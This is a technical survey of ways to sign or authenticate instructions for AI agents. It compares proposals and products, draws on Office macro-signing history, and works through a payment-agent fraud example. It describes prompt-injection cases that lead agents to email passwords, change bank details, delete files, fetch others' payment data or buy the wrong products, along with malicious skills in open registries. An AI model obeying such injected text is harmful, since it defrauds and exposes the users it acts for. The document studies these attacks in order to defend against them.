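Copilot's current filters don't use signatures, but researchers and companies have proposed several ways to authenticate instructions, and some already sell or distribute products based on the idea. The schemes differ most in where the check takes place. Some rely on a language model to respect a label or code word, while others use ordinary software to verify a signature or permission and block the action if the check fails.

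### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposes replacing sensitive command words with codes that rarely occur in ordinary language. When a user asks an assistant to delete a file, an encoder (another language model) changes "delete" to "toeowx". The developer instructs or further trains the assistant's model to output the real deletion command only when it reads "toeowx". If it reads "delete", perhaps in a malicious email, it outputs a command that the surrounding software treats as an error.

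The scheme uses a secret code word shared by the encoder and the model, not a digital signature as its name suggests. Anyone who learns the code word can put it in any sentence. The code word also doesn't protect the rest of the instruction, so an attacker who intercepted "toeowx this file" could change which file the assistant deletes. The model has to recognise the code word, so the secret must be in its instructions or its training, where another prompt injection might extract it.

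In Suo's tests, none of the attackers' commands produced a deletion. A version based on GPT-4 also carried out all the legitimate commands, but a smaller model with extra training carried out only 73% of the legitimate commands in various languages. The published percentages are all consistent with groups of 30 sentences, so the tests were probably small. The simulated attackers used ordinary deletion commands, and Suo does not report any attempt to extract the code word.

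### Permissions attached to a request

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) moves permission checks out of the model. The user's device adds a block of permissions to each request, listing what the agent may do at that moment. These can depend, for example, on whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. The model processes the request as usual, and the server compares each tool call with the permissions before running it.

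In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a chicken sandwich recipe from a cooking website. The permissions allow the agent to read web pages, so the server runs the call to fetch the recipe. The recipe contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The model follows it and requests the email tool, but the server refuses because the request did not come with permission to send email.

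The cryptography in Chan's scheme is less convincing. The device attaches a public key rather than an ordinary signature, and the server checks whether that key matches the private key it holds for those permissions. An attacker who had seen a request with broad permissions could presumably copy both the permissions and the public key into another request. A conventional signature covering the permissions, the request and the time would make this much harder.

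Chan acknowledges that the scheme cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. If a user has allowed the agent to read private files, the server will run a call to read them even when an attacker's text prompted the call.

### Signed labels in the prompt

In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) used conventional signatures to label the parts of a prompt. The application divides the prompt into segments and puts a tag around each one, stating whether it contains instructions or content and how far to trust it. It then signs each segment together with its tag. Before the prompt reaches the model, ordinary software acting as a gateway verifies the signatures with the public key and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails.

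The application signs untrusted text too. A valid signature on a restaurant review therefore confirms that the application labelled the review as untrusted, not that the reviewer is honest. The model must then act on the label, and Peh's prototype gave it six rules for doing so, one of which was never to treat untrusted text as instructions.

Peh tested the system on restaurant reviews with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some reviews contained a false end-of-review marker followed by an instruction to give a rating of 100. Of 300 attacks, 260 succeeded without the labels and rules, and none succeeded with them.

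This experiment doesn't show that the signatures helped, because the protected prompts had labels, rules and signatures, and the others had none of these. None of the 300 attacks tried to forge a label, so unsigned labels with the same rules would probably have worked about as well. In a separate test with one forged label, the gateway found the invalid signature and rejected the prompt. An application that assembles the whole prompt itself could also stop such forgeries without cryptography, by converting the characters that open a tag into harmless text. Signatures are more useful when labelled text passes through several systems before it reaches the model.

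Peh calls the results a proof of concept and notes that the tests covered only two types of attack. Stronger attackers adapt their text to the defence they face, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including one that marks untrusted text. Peh expects the approach to become more reliable once developers train models to recognise the labels.

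*A2AS* (2025) describes a similar use of prompt tags. Its software computes a hash from a prompt's content, origin and other details, puts the hash in the tag, and validates the prompt before the model processes it. Developers can reject prompts whose hashes don't match.

### Prompt lineage and shrinking permissions

An agent often turns one request into many smaller ones. If a user asks it to analyse quarterly sales, it may generate instructions to search a folder, open a report and extract figures. An attacker who controls the report can influence the later instructions, even if the user's request was authentic.

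*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes "authenticated prompts" and "authenticated context". Each new authenticated prompt records its lineage by including the text and signature of both the prompt it came from (its parent) and the user's original request (the root). The agent's software signs the new prompt with the agent's private key.

Each prompt also has a policy that lists allowed resources (A), denied resources (D) and other constraints, such as read-only access. The software calculates a new prompt's policy from those of its parent, the tool and the organisation:

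```
A_new = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_organisation
D_new = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_organisation
```

The combined policy allows only what all three policies allow (∩) and denies anything that any of them denies (∪). It applies the strictest version of each other constraint. Permissions can shrink from one prompt to the next but never grow, and a resource denied at the start stays denied. Rajagopalan and Rao prove these properties, which follow directly from how the sets combine.

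Software at each tool then verifies the signature on the request and checks the request against the policy before running anything. Suppose the payment agent from the earlier example may read invoices and make payments but may not change bank details. A malicious invoice leads the model to request a change of bank details. The agent's software signs that request with a genuine key, so the signature is valid, but the tool rejects it because the policy inherited from the root prompt forbids the change. Here the policy provides the protection, and the signature only prevents someone from altering the policy in transit.

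Authenticated context protects the agent's stored history. After each tool call, the software computes a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the request and the tool's result:

```
H_new = SHA256(H_previous || request signature || result)
```

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and || joins the items end to end. If someone changes an old result or inserts a false message, the hashes no longer match. Each request also includes a sequence number, so an attacker can't simply resend an old signed request.

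The chain can show that a tool returned a particular text, but not that the text is trustworthy. If the invoice was already malicious when the agent first opened it, the chain will include the malicious text and still be intact.

### The claim of 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives and added 1.8% overhead. They list 24 attacks in six categories:

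- **Injection:** the attacker puts instructions into text that the agent reads.
- **Obfuscation:** the attacker disguises a forbidden request, for example by splitting a file name into pieces.
- **Semantic drift:** the attacker rewords a forbidden request so that it seems harmless.
- **Context poisoning:** the attacker falsifies the agent's history.
- **Tool chaining:** the attacker combines permitted steps to reach a forbidden result.
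- **Replay:** the attacker reuses an old prompt or approval.

The appendix names the mechanism that should stop each attack, but Rajagopalan and Rao do not say which language models they used, how often they ran each attack, or how many harmless tasks they tried when looking for false positives. They promise full details after a conference accepts the paper, and the appendix still contains a placeholder note about keeping the descriptions concise. Without these details, the 100% figure is hard to interpret and outsiders cannot repeat the test. The six categories also may not cover every attack, although Rajagopalan and Rao call them exhaustive.

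Detecting semantic drift also depends partly on language models. An optional validator compares the current request with the user's original one and estimates how far they have diverged. For one attack, three models vote on whether the request is an attempt to get credentials. Rajagopalan and Rao call this layer advisory in one table but list its guarantee as cryptographic in another. A signature can protect the original request from changes but can't establish that a later request has the same purpose.

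Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which has a commercial interest in the result because the system extends its platform. The policy proofs do not depend on the experiment, but the paper acknowledges that the software enforces whatever policy an organisation writes, even an incomplete or mistaken one, and does not prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

### Signing instructions before an agent starts

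Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?* describes the product closest to a signed payment procedure. Keyfactor sells software for managing certificates and signatures, and recommends signing instructions for agents the way companies already sign code.

1. An authorised employee writes an instruction, such as a procedure for an agent to follow.
2. A central signing service checks whether the employee may sign that type of instruction. If so, it signs the instruction with a private key that the company keeps in a hardware security module, a device designed to prevent anyone from copying the key.
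3. The service distributes the instruction with its signature and certificates.
4. Before the agent starts, ordinary software checks the signature, whether the certificate leads back to the company's own root certificate, and whether the timestamp is recent enough.
5. If a check fails, the software records the failure and does not give the instruction to the agent.

Requiring a recent timestamp makes it harder to reuse an old instruction. But if the finance department replaced its payment procedure in the morning and the software accepted signatures up to a day old, the software could accept both the old and new versions that afternoon. A standing procedure would also need a new signature each time the previous one passed the age limit. Keyfactor suggests limits of seconds or minutes for live sessions and up to hours for scheduled work.

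Keyfactor recommends signatures for procedures, standing instructions, approvals, messages that hand tasks from one agent to another, and lists of permitted tools. It excludes ordinary chat messages, tool results, retrieved documents and the model's own output. The finance department's procedure would be signed, but the supplier's invoice would not. Keyfactor acknowledges that signing doesn't prove an instruction is safe and doesn't cover what the agent reads after it starts. Its claim to address prompt injection "at its root" is too strong, because the agent reads malicious invoices and web pages after it starts.

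For the remaining risks, the company recommends checking whether the signer had authority for that type of instruction, using another AI system to look for dangerous content, and asking a person to approve actions with serious consequences. It also recommends checking whether the certificate has been revoked. Agents can verify signatures offline, but to check for revocation they need a network connection or a supplied copy of the revocation data.

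### Signed skills and registered tool servers

A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that adds to what an agent can do. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains text for the model to follow. A company that installs a skill therefore accepts someone else's instructions as well as their code.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how the company signs the skills it publishes. NVIDIA holds the private key and supplies a root certificate for checking the signature, which covers every file in the folder except the signature file itself. A user or an automated installation process runs a verification program, and the check should fail if anyone has changed a file or added an unsigned one. An option makes the program ignore added files, but NVIDIA advises against using it for production releases without a documented reason. With that option, an attacker could add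 a script and the check would still pass, a gap similar to the one in Word's partial document signatures.

According to *Agent Skill Trust Pipeline*, NVIDIA signs a skill only after scanning it for risky behaviour and testing whether it improves an agent's performance. The signature lets customers confirm that they have the version NVIDIA reviewed. NVIDIA warns that the signature does not prove the skill is safe, and describes the signing programme as a public experiment. The signature check works only if someone runs it on the installed folder and again after any later change.

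Microsoft has developed a registry for tool servers, programs that give agents access to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists the requirements for inclusion. A publisher must sign the server's code, give its package an identity that Windows recognises, and declare the privileges the server needs. The server must undergo security testing of its interfaces and may not change its tool descriptions while running. The model reads those descriptions, so a server that could change them could pass a review and later add malicious instructions.

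Administrators can control which servers each agent may use, according to Microsoft. This resembles a trusted-publisher list, but each permission covers a particular agent and server rather than everything a publisher signs.

Servers without a package identity do not appear in the registry by default. Microsoft says a user can make them accessible by turning on the Windows setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors". The setting is intended for testing, according to Microsoft's guide to bundled servers, parts of which cover unreleased software. Researchers at Origin examined the feature and found that developers did not have to register tool servers with Windows. An agent that connected directly to an unregistered server would therefore avoid the registry's requirements.

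### Malicious skills in open registries

Criminals have mostly avoided signature checks by publishing in places that did not rely on such checks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of the total, in the open registry ClawHub. In June 2026, the European Union's computer emergency team described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

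A broader study, also cited by *SKILLLITE*, found far fewer malicious skills. It examined 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed from the skills' behaviour that 157 were malicious, or about 0.16%. The ClawHub figure comes from a single registry that attackers had targeted, and the broader study counted only confirmed cases, so neither gives a reliable rate for skills in general.

ClawHub uses VirusTotal and a language model to scan skills after publication, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). A user could therefore install a malicious skill before the scan finds it. The scan also cannot determine whether a skill's description matches what its code does, or whether several harmless-looking skills become dangerous when combined.

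Signing by verified publishers would prevent some of this. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) predicts that it would stop impostors from using names that resemble a genuine publisher's and make a publisher's repository harder to take over. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends author signatures and advises users to stay on a particular version so that compromised updates are not installed automatically. But approving every update would inconvenience people who expect skills to update automatically. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) still listed a signing protocol for skill registries as future work.

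A malicious SKILL.md can do harm even if it has a valid signature. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that defences which separate trusted instructions from untrusted data cannot stop such a skill, because the agent already treats its text as trusted. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that software should treat a skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it, regardless of who signed it or which registry it came from. He also warns against asking a person to approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. With enough requests, people would approve them without thinking, much as Office users got used to clicking "Enable Content".

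### Exact checks and permitted actions

The table compares the main schemes. "Authenticated prompts" refers to Rajagopalan and Rao's system.

| Scheme | What it authenticates | Who holds the key or secret | What performs the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | A command word | The user's encoder and the model | The model |
| Encrypted Prompt | Permissions for a request | The server | Server software, before a tool call |
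| Prompt Fencing | Text and its trust label | The application | A gateway checks the signature, and the model interprets the label |
| Authenticated prompts | A prompt, its lineage and its policy | The agent's software | Software at each tool |
| Keyfactor's prompt signing | Instructions prepared in advance | The company | Software that runs before the agent starts |
| NVIDIA's signed skills | A folder of instructions and code | NVIDIA | A verification program that the user or installer runs |
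| Windows tool servers | The server's code and identity | The server's publisher | Windows, for servers in its registry |

Software can check exactly whether a signature matches a document and a key, and it can reliably block a forbidden tool call if every call goes through it. But a label cannot force a model to ignore an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend designing the system so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger harmful actions.

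In one of their designs, a model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model with tools plans the work without seeing that text. For the payment agent, the first model could extract the invoice amount, and ordinary software could check that it is a number before using it in a payment. An instruction hidden in the invoice could not reach the model that controls payments. The supplier could still state a false amount, so the software would need to compare the amount with the purchase order.

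*Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that formal limits on actions give strong guarantees but make agents less flexible. An agent that can use any tool is more useful for unexpected tasks, but an attacker can also do more with it.

In payment software, an attacker can influence a decision without breaking a signature. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs the purchase request, the merchant signs the shopping cart, and the user's wallet signs the payment. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested what a malicious merchant could do by changing a product description.

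Three kinds of attack succeeded against the models that AP2's sample agents use by default, or their direct successor. In 90% of tests, the first kind made the agent fetch another user's payment details. In 56%, the second made it put items in the cart that did not match what the user had seen. In 73.3%, the third made it choose a more expensive product. The third kind needed no instruction, only a false claim about a product's stock or its relation to another product, and the resulting cart still had valid signatures and matched the merchant's listing.

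AP2's designers have a strong reply to this kind of result because their protocol tries to limit the damage from prompt injection. Their security document calls preventing it "infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. A user's signed request can include constraints, such as a maximum price or a list of approved merchants, and software checks them before completing the payment. Rajagopalan and Rao make a similar argument for their system, in which the limits apply however the model behaves, so rewording an attack cannot remove them.

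That reply is convincing for actions that somebody has thought to forbid. However, AP2's sample agent for user-confirmed purchases left the constraints empty and looked up payment methods before there was a cart to check. Louck and colleagues propose software that ties each lookup to the current user and compares the cart with the displayed listing. In their tests, it blocked the first two kinds of attack without stopping any legitimate purchase. It could not recognise the false product claim, so it asks the user to confirm spending that the original request did not authorise. Stating a budget avoids these extra confirmations, but a merchant could still persuade the agent to buy the wrong product within that budget.

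Other researchers monitor what an agent does after it has started. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supercomputers, where a hijacked agent may have a valid login and permission to read all of a user's files. A signed profile lists the files, tools and network addresses that the agent needs for its current task, and software outside the agent watches for violations. In controlled tests, the profile's rules alone detected 75% of attacks. Adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%, but only for attacks that produced recognisable patterns. The system checked the evidence every second, so an agent might complete a harmful action before the software suspended its job.

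## What the Office cases imply for signed documents that instruct agents

Office can disable a macro and still display the rest of the document, but any text that an agent's model reads may influence what the agent does. A signature can therefore give a document authority over an agent, but an unsigned document can still do harm if the model reads it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an agent, draws the same lesson from recent defences: "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". Text can have this influence without claiming authority. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) put a casual request to delete files, with a reason, into agents' stored memory, and all ten models tested carried it out in a simulated file system. Standing instructions that prohibited deletion largely prevented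 this kind of failure, but a company would have to think of each prohibition in advance.

Nobody appears to have tested rules like Office's on agents that follow signed documents, so the advice below is inferred from the Office record, except where a study of agents supports it.

### Taking tools away from the agent

Software can still limit what an agent does after it has read unsigned text, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. If the software removes the payment tool when the agent opens an unsigned letter, the letter cannot cause a payment, however persuasive it is. The agent is then much like Word with macros disabled.

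The drawback is that the agent can no longer pay the invoice that came with the letter. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how such restrictions spread, which researchers call "label creep". Once an agent received restricted data, the same restriction applied to everything it did afterwards and to the work of any agent it passed the data to.

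In tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced restricted data, sending all communication through one central agent restricted about 5 percentage points more calls than letting the agents exchange data directly. But restrictions spread even in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to lift them. Their simulation used no language model, so it shows how many actions a strict rule could affect but not how much useful work a real agent would lose.

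*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss with real models. In its system, a temporary copy of the agent reads the untrusted page. The copy can return only values in a fixed form, such as a number within a range or one option from a list, and the main agent keeps its tools. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the system completed 88% of a set of office tasks. Without the temporary copies it completed 56.5%, and without its suggestions for getting past a block it completed 35%. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions, so the simpler ones completed fewer tasks without a measurable gain in security. However, the tasks repeated only 20 scenarios, and a hostile page could still make the copy return a false number.

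The loss also depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little if it fixes its steps before reading anything, because a stranger's email should rarely determine those steps. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more if it can't read the results, because it can't judge whether they answer the question. Eric Lawrence gives a harder example on his blog, text/plain, where a user asks an agent to book a restaurant, order flowers and email a reminder. An agent without access to the user's data and logins is safer but can't do these tasks.

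A payment agent is probably closer to the email assistant. It needs only a few values from each invoice, such as the supplier, the amount and the account number, and ordinary software can check all of them.

### The Office cases compared

The table includes Copilot because it shows what happens when the only check is on the wording of a text.

| Case | What was checked | What overrode the check | How it failed | What repaired it |
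|---|---|---|---|---|
| High setting, from Word 2000 | A trusted signature on the macro | A lower security level, or a folder for installed templates | Most IT departments let users decide instead, according to Microsoft | Nothing by default, though a company can still require listed signers |
| Notification bar, from 2007 | A trusted publisher's signature, and otherwise the user's decision | One or more clicks | Lures persuaded people to click | The 2022 block, for files from the internet |
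| Mark of the Web | The file's recorded origin | "Unblock" or a Trusted Location | Archives, USB sticks and sync programs lost the mark | Separate fixes to Windows and to archive programs |
| The 2022 block | The internet mark | A trusted publisher's signature, a Trusted Location or an earlier approval | Criminals changed to methods without macros, such as ClickFix | No single measure |
| Analysis ToolPak | Microsoft's signature on the macro | Nothing, as the signature stayed valid | Unsigned cells determined what the macro loaded | Excel stopped signed code from loading unsigned XLLs |
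| Signed Word documents | The parts of the file that the signature listed | Nothing, as Office still reported a valid signature | Unsigned additions could cover the signed page | Fixes for four of five attacks in one edition of Office 2021 |
| Public code-signing certificates | The publisher's identity | Nothing, as the certificates were genuine | Criminals used stolen keys and false identities | Revocation, often late, or a closed list of publishers |
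| Copilot in Word | Whether text looked like an attack | Nothing | Måløy reworded his instructions | No complete fix when he published |

In all of these failures, attackers used exceptions that existed for convenience or changed something the check did not cover, without breaking the mathematics of a digital signature. Microsoft's fix to Excel is the most useful model for agents because it limited what signed code could do, so Microsoft did not have to predict which cells an attacker would edit.

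### A payment under Office's rule

Suppose the finance department had signed a looser procedure than the one in the earlier example, telling the payment agent to pay each supplier invoice to the account named on it. The agent handles about 40 invoices a day, and the bank lets it send at most €400,000 a day. A criminal emails an invoice for €60,000 that uses a real supplier's name and the criminal's own account number.

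Under Office's rule for macros, a trusted signature overrides a file's origin. Software that followed this rule would find finance's valid signature on the procedure and give the agent full use of the payment tool, even though the invoice came from outside. The agent would then pay €60,000 to the criminal.

The agent followed its instructions exactly, and the invoice contained no hidden text or commands. The signature covered the words "the account named on the invoice" but not the account number, just as Microsoft's signature on the Analysis ToolPak covered the macro but not the cells. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for checks on agents' actions, lists several things that a signature on an action does not establish, including whether someone has approved a changed destination and whether a permission is still current and unused.

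The procedure doesn't limit the amount, so the criminal could have asked for €400,000. A thief with the finance department's private key could take the same amount by signing a new procedure that sends everything to one account. Under this rule, stealing the key gains an attacker no more than sending a false invoice, which is much easier.

Criminals already use this kind of fraud on people. In business email compromise, they hijack or imitate an email account to get a company to send them money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud.

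### The same payment under a narrower rule

Now suppose the signature allows only one action, paying a supplier invoice, up to €5,000 per invoice and €20,000 a day. Larger invoices go to the financial controller. The invoice stays labeled as coming from outside the company, so nothing in it can give the agent another tool or change the supplier list. If the account number is not on that list, the payment waits until an employee calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had. Ordinary software enforces these rules.

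The €60,000 invoice now goes to the controller. If the criminal asks for €4,900, the payment waits because the account is new. If the employee calls the real supplier, they learn that the invoice is false and reject it. If they approve the account without calling, the criminal receives €4,900 and can send more invoices until the total reaches the daily limit. A limit per invoice would not be enough, because 80 invoices of €5,000 would again add up to €400,000.

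The effect of a stolen key depends on where the company keeps the limits. If the software takes them from the signed procedure, the thief can sign a new version that permits €400,000 and requires no telephone call. If the payment software also has its own limits, which the finance key cannot change, those limits still apply to the thief's new procedure.

The table shows the most the company could lose in one day, assuming that the controller rejects false invoices above the limit.

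| Attack | Office's rule | Narrower rule, limits only in the procedure | Narrower rule, limits also in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices, and the employee calls the supplier | €400,000 | €0 | €0 |
| False invoices, and the employee approves without calling | €400,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| False invoices from a dishonest supplier on the list | €400,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Stolen key, and the employee would call about a new account | €400,000 | €400,000 | €0 |
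| Stolen key, and the employee would approve without calling | €400,000 | €400,000 | €20,000 |

The narrower rule also creates some work. If two of the 40 invoices exceed €5,000 and one of the others names a new account, people have to deal with three invoices a day, which takes half an hour at ten minutes each. The other invoices have to fit within the daily limit, so a company with larger bills would need a higher limit and would risk a larger loss.

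Checking an invoice against a purchase order, as the original procedure required, would make the dishonest supplier's fraud harder. An accountant interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommends confirming that a new supplier is real before adding it to the payment system, and keeping the list of suppliers as small as possible. He expects fraudsters to use AI to fake company documents, so the documents a new supplier sends are weak evidence that it is real.

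Leong tested a similar separation between a permission and its use. Software outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records. It also prevented any deletion outside the permitted folder, despite 83 attempts. But a component with a valid permission still caused deletions inside the folder in 31 of 42 trials. The €20,000 in the payment example is the same kind of remaining risk. Leong says the results test whether fixed checks work correctly and don't show that the checks resist a determined attacker. The results need independent confirmation because Leong withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper and did not publish the data with the revised one.

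### Who may sign

A company should keep its own list of keys that may sign instructions, and accept no others. Such a list would have excluded Fox Tempest's certificates. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists sources for macro-signing certificates. The company's own certificate authority is the natural choice among them for agents, because the signers are the company's own departments.

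A publisher on Office's trusted list can sign any kind of macro. An agent's software could instead record which kinds of instruction each key may sign. If the finance department's key could sign only payment procedures and the personnel department's key only leave policies, someone who stole the personnel key could not use it to authorise a payment. Changing the payment limits should require a different key or an administrator, because otherwise someone who stole the finance key could remove the limits.

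Microsoft advises companies to manage trusted publishers centrally where possible. The same advice applies to the signers that agents trust, because if employees can add signers themselves, an attacker can trick them into adding a malicious one.

### What the signature covers

The signature should cover the exact text that the model receives. With NVISO's altered macro, the reviewer read one version of the code and Word ran another. Something similar could happen with a procedure written in Word if the reviewer looks at the formatted page and the model receives plain text, including any white text on a white background.

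The finance department could avoid this by converting the procedure to plain text before anyone approves it. The reviewer would read that text, the department would sign it, and the software would pass the same characters to the model. If the software later converted the procedure differently, the signature would no longer match, and the department would have to review the text again.

The software should also reject a file with unsigned additions, since the researchers in Bochum could use such additions to cover a signed Word page. If a procedure refers to a spreadsheet of bank details, finance can sign the spreadsheet too, or the software can treat its contents as outside data.

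### What the signature permits

In Office, a trusted signature lets a macro do anything VBA can do and switches off other protections. A signature on a document that instructs an agent should name the permitted actions and leave every other check on. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example of such a permission in a signed record that names a financial risk tool, allows the agent to read and analyse data with it, and specifies the applicable policy and validity period.

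The same limit should apply when a person tells an agent to follow someone else's document. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of the request "follow this recipe", which authorises the recipe's actions only within the task the user delegated. The agent could set a timer if the recipe included that step, but it could not send an email.

Agents should also check for an administrator's prohibition before checking for a trusted signature, whereas Office checks the signature first. A document's origin can also take priority over its signature, as it does for Excel add-ins.

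### Old versions

Vulnerable copies of the Analysis ToolPak kept valid signatures for years, and an old payment procedure could also keep its valid signature. The signed text should therefore include a version number and an expiry date, and the software should check a central record of the current version.

With an expiry date alone, a replaced procedure would stay usable until it expired. If procedures expire after 90 days and finance replaces one after ten, the old version stays usable for another 80 days. Shorter periods reduce this delay but require more frequent signing. A company with 50 procedures that expire every month would need 600 signatures a year.

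The central record avoids most of that work, but the agent must be able to reach it. If it cannot, the software should stop making payments. Otherwise, an attacker could bring back an old procedure by blocking the connection. Approval for a single payment needs a stricter rule. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact tool call, so the approval cannot authorise a later payment or one to a different account.

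### User overrides

An agent should not have an equivalent of Office's "Enable Content" button, which would let an employee accept an unsigned procedure. If a procedure is missing or its signature is invalid, the employee should have to get a new version from the signer.

Microsoft still leaves some of this decision to users, telling them not to enable content with a missing or invalid signature unless they are sure the code comes from a reliable source. But the signature has not helped people much if they have to judge the source themselves.

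Banning all exceptions would be risky too, because the company still has to pay its staff if the signature check fails on payday. An employee could pay them by hand in the bank's system, where the usual limits and second approvals apply. The agent would remain blocked, and the inconvenience would give finance a reason to repair the signature.

People also have to approve some of the agent's actions, such as payments to new accounts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. In the payment example, an employee checks one new account a day and has time to make a telephone call about it, but would not have time to call about each one if there were forty a day.

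### Copies and summaries

Måløy's attack on Copilot shows why a document that an agent creates should inherit the label of its least trusted source. If a label is missing, as the Mark of the Web often is, the software should treat the text as external.

Comparing wording is not enough to trace an agent's output to its source. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted data can spread when a model rewords it, bases a decision on it, or stores it in memory for a later session. Their detection system outperformed an existing method on a benchmark of 400 scenarios. However, it works offline, so it could help an investigator explain a false payment but could not stop one in progress.

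A summary of a signed procedure should have no authority of its own, because the model might leave out the condition about new accounts, or an attacker's invoice might have influenced what it wrote. The agent can use the summary for orientation, but the payment software should look up the original. This is stricter than the rule in Rajagopalan and Rao's system, where a derived prompt can keep its parent's permissions but cannot gain new ones.

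Summaries can also distort approvals. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), a study of chains of agents, distinguishes between claiming that something is authorised and verifying that claim. An email might say that finance has approved a supplier's new account. If an agent shortens this to "new account approved" and passes it on, the next agent can't tell that nobody checked the claim. The software should therefore keep the result of the check in a separate field that the model cannot edit.

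A company also needs a way to remove these labels, or most of its documents would soon carry them. An employee could remove the label from a report by reviewing and signing it, but would have to see the same plain text as the model.

### Trusted sites with strangers' text

A company might try to avoid much of this by letting its agent read only trusted websites. Lawrence argues on text/plain that this would not work well, because there is no general list of trustworthy sites. Microsoft's SmartScreen has a list of high-traffic sites, but they are on it because they are unlikely to host phishing, malware or technical-support scams. Even a site with a good reputation may contain comments, advertisements and extracts from other sites, any of which could carry instructions for an agent.

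According to Lawrence, blocking known bad sites doesn't solve the problem either. The set of bad sites grows constantly, and today's security services would probably not recognise a site that attacks agents.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a real flaw in a bank's website, which had an AI chatbot that could read customers' data and trigger actions. A stranger could send a customer a transfer with malicious code in the payment reference. If the customer then asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the code could run in the web page and compromise the banking session. The bank quickly fixed the flaw after Positive Security reported it. This was a web-scripting attack, not a prompt injection, but it exploited the same weakness, a stranger's text in a trusted source.

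Office has a similar weakness. Microsoft warns that if a company makes its SharePoint domain a trusted site, anyone who can add files there could add one with macros.

An agent's software should therefore record who wrote each piece of text as well as which system supplied it. In the payment example, the company's supplier database might contain names and account numbers that finance has checked, along with notes that suppliers wrote. The notes should count as outside text even though the database is internal.

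### The case against signing

A signed document has to be reviewed and signed again each time it changes. A company that changes each of its 200 procedures four times a year would have to review and sign 800 versions. At half an hour each, this would take 400 hours a year, not counting the work of protecting keys and replacing certificates. Outflank found that creating secure signed macros was much more complex than expected, partly because of old features and limited documentation. Procedures in ordinary language may be easier to read than VBA, but a reviewer also has to consider how a model might misunderstand them.

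Existing unsigned documents are a bigger obstacle for many companies. Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Office Enterprise v1.1.0 L1.audit*, which reproduces a widely used set of security recommendations, warns that requiring a trusted signer disables every unsigned macro. It suggests moving macros that must keep working to a Trusted Location, where they run whether or not they are signed. Outflank often found such locations badly configured, in some cases covering a user's entire downloads folder.

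A company with thousands of old procedures would be tempted to create a trusted folder for its agent, or to sign everything at once without review. It would be safer to sign only the procedures that let an agent pay money, delete records or take other serious actions. The agent could still read the rest for information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk of prompt injection in a company's internal material low, partly because the company can probably find out which employee was responsible. But they suggest that a company might scan a collection too large to check by hand.

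Signatures can also make people too confident. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) argues that attackers have misused legitimate signed software so effectively that a trusted company's signature is no longer meaningful evidence of what a program will do. This claim is too strong for a company's own list of signers, since the company can review what it signs. But it is a fair warning about programs that load or run other people's code, and an agent that follows a signed procedure while reading strangers' invoices is in a similar position.

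Models may have the same problem. *Silence Is Endorsement* cites research in which endorsements from a higher authority raised models' confidence in wrong answers and could make them abandon a correct judgement. Telling a model that finance signed a procedure might therefore make the model less likely to question a mistake in the procedure. To avoid this, the software can check the signature without mentioning it to the model.

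In the payment example, the limits and the telephone call would prevent most of the loss from false invoices even if the procedure were unsigned. The signature helps only when somebody tries to change or replace the procedure. A company that has to choose between signing the procedure and setting limits should therefore set the limits first. If the procedure stays in a database that only the finance department can edit, a signature adds little. It is more useful when the company sends the document to subsidiaries by email or through shared folders, because many people could alter it on the way.
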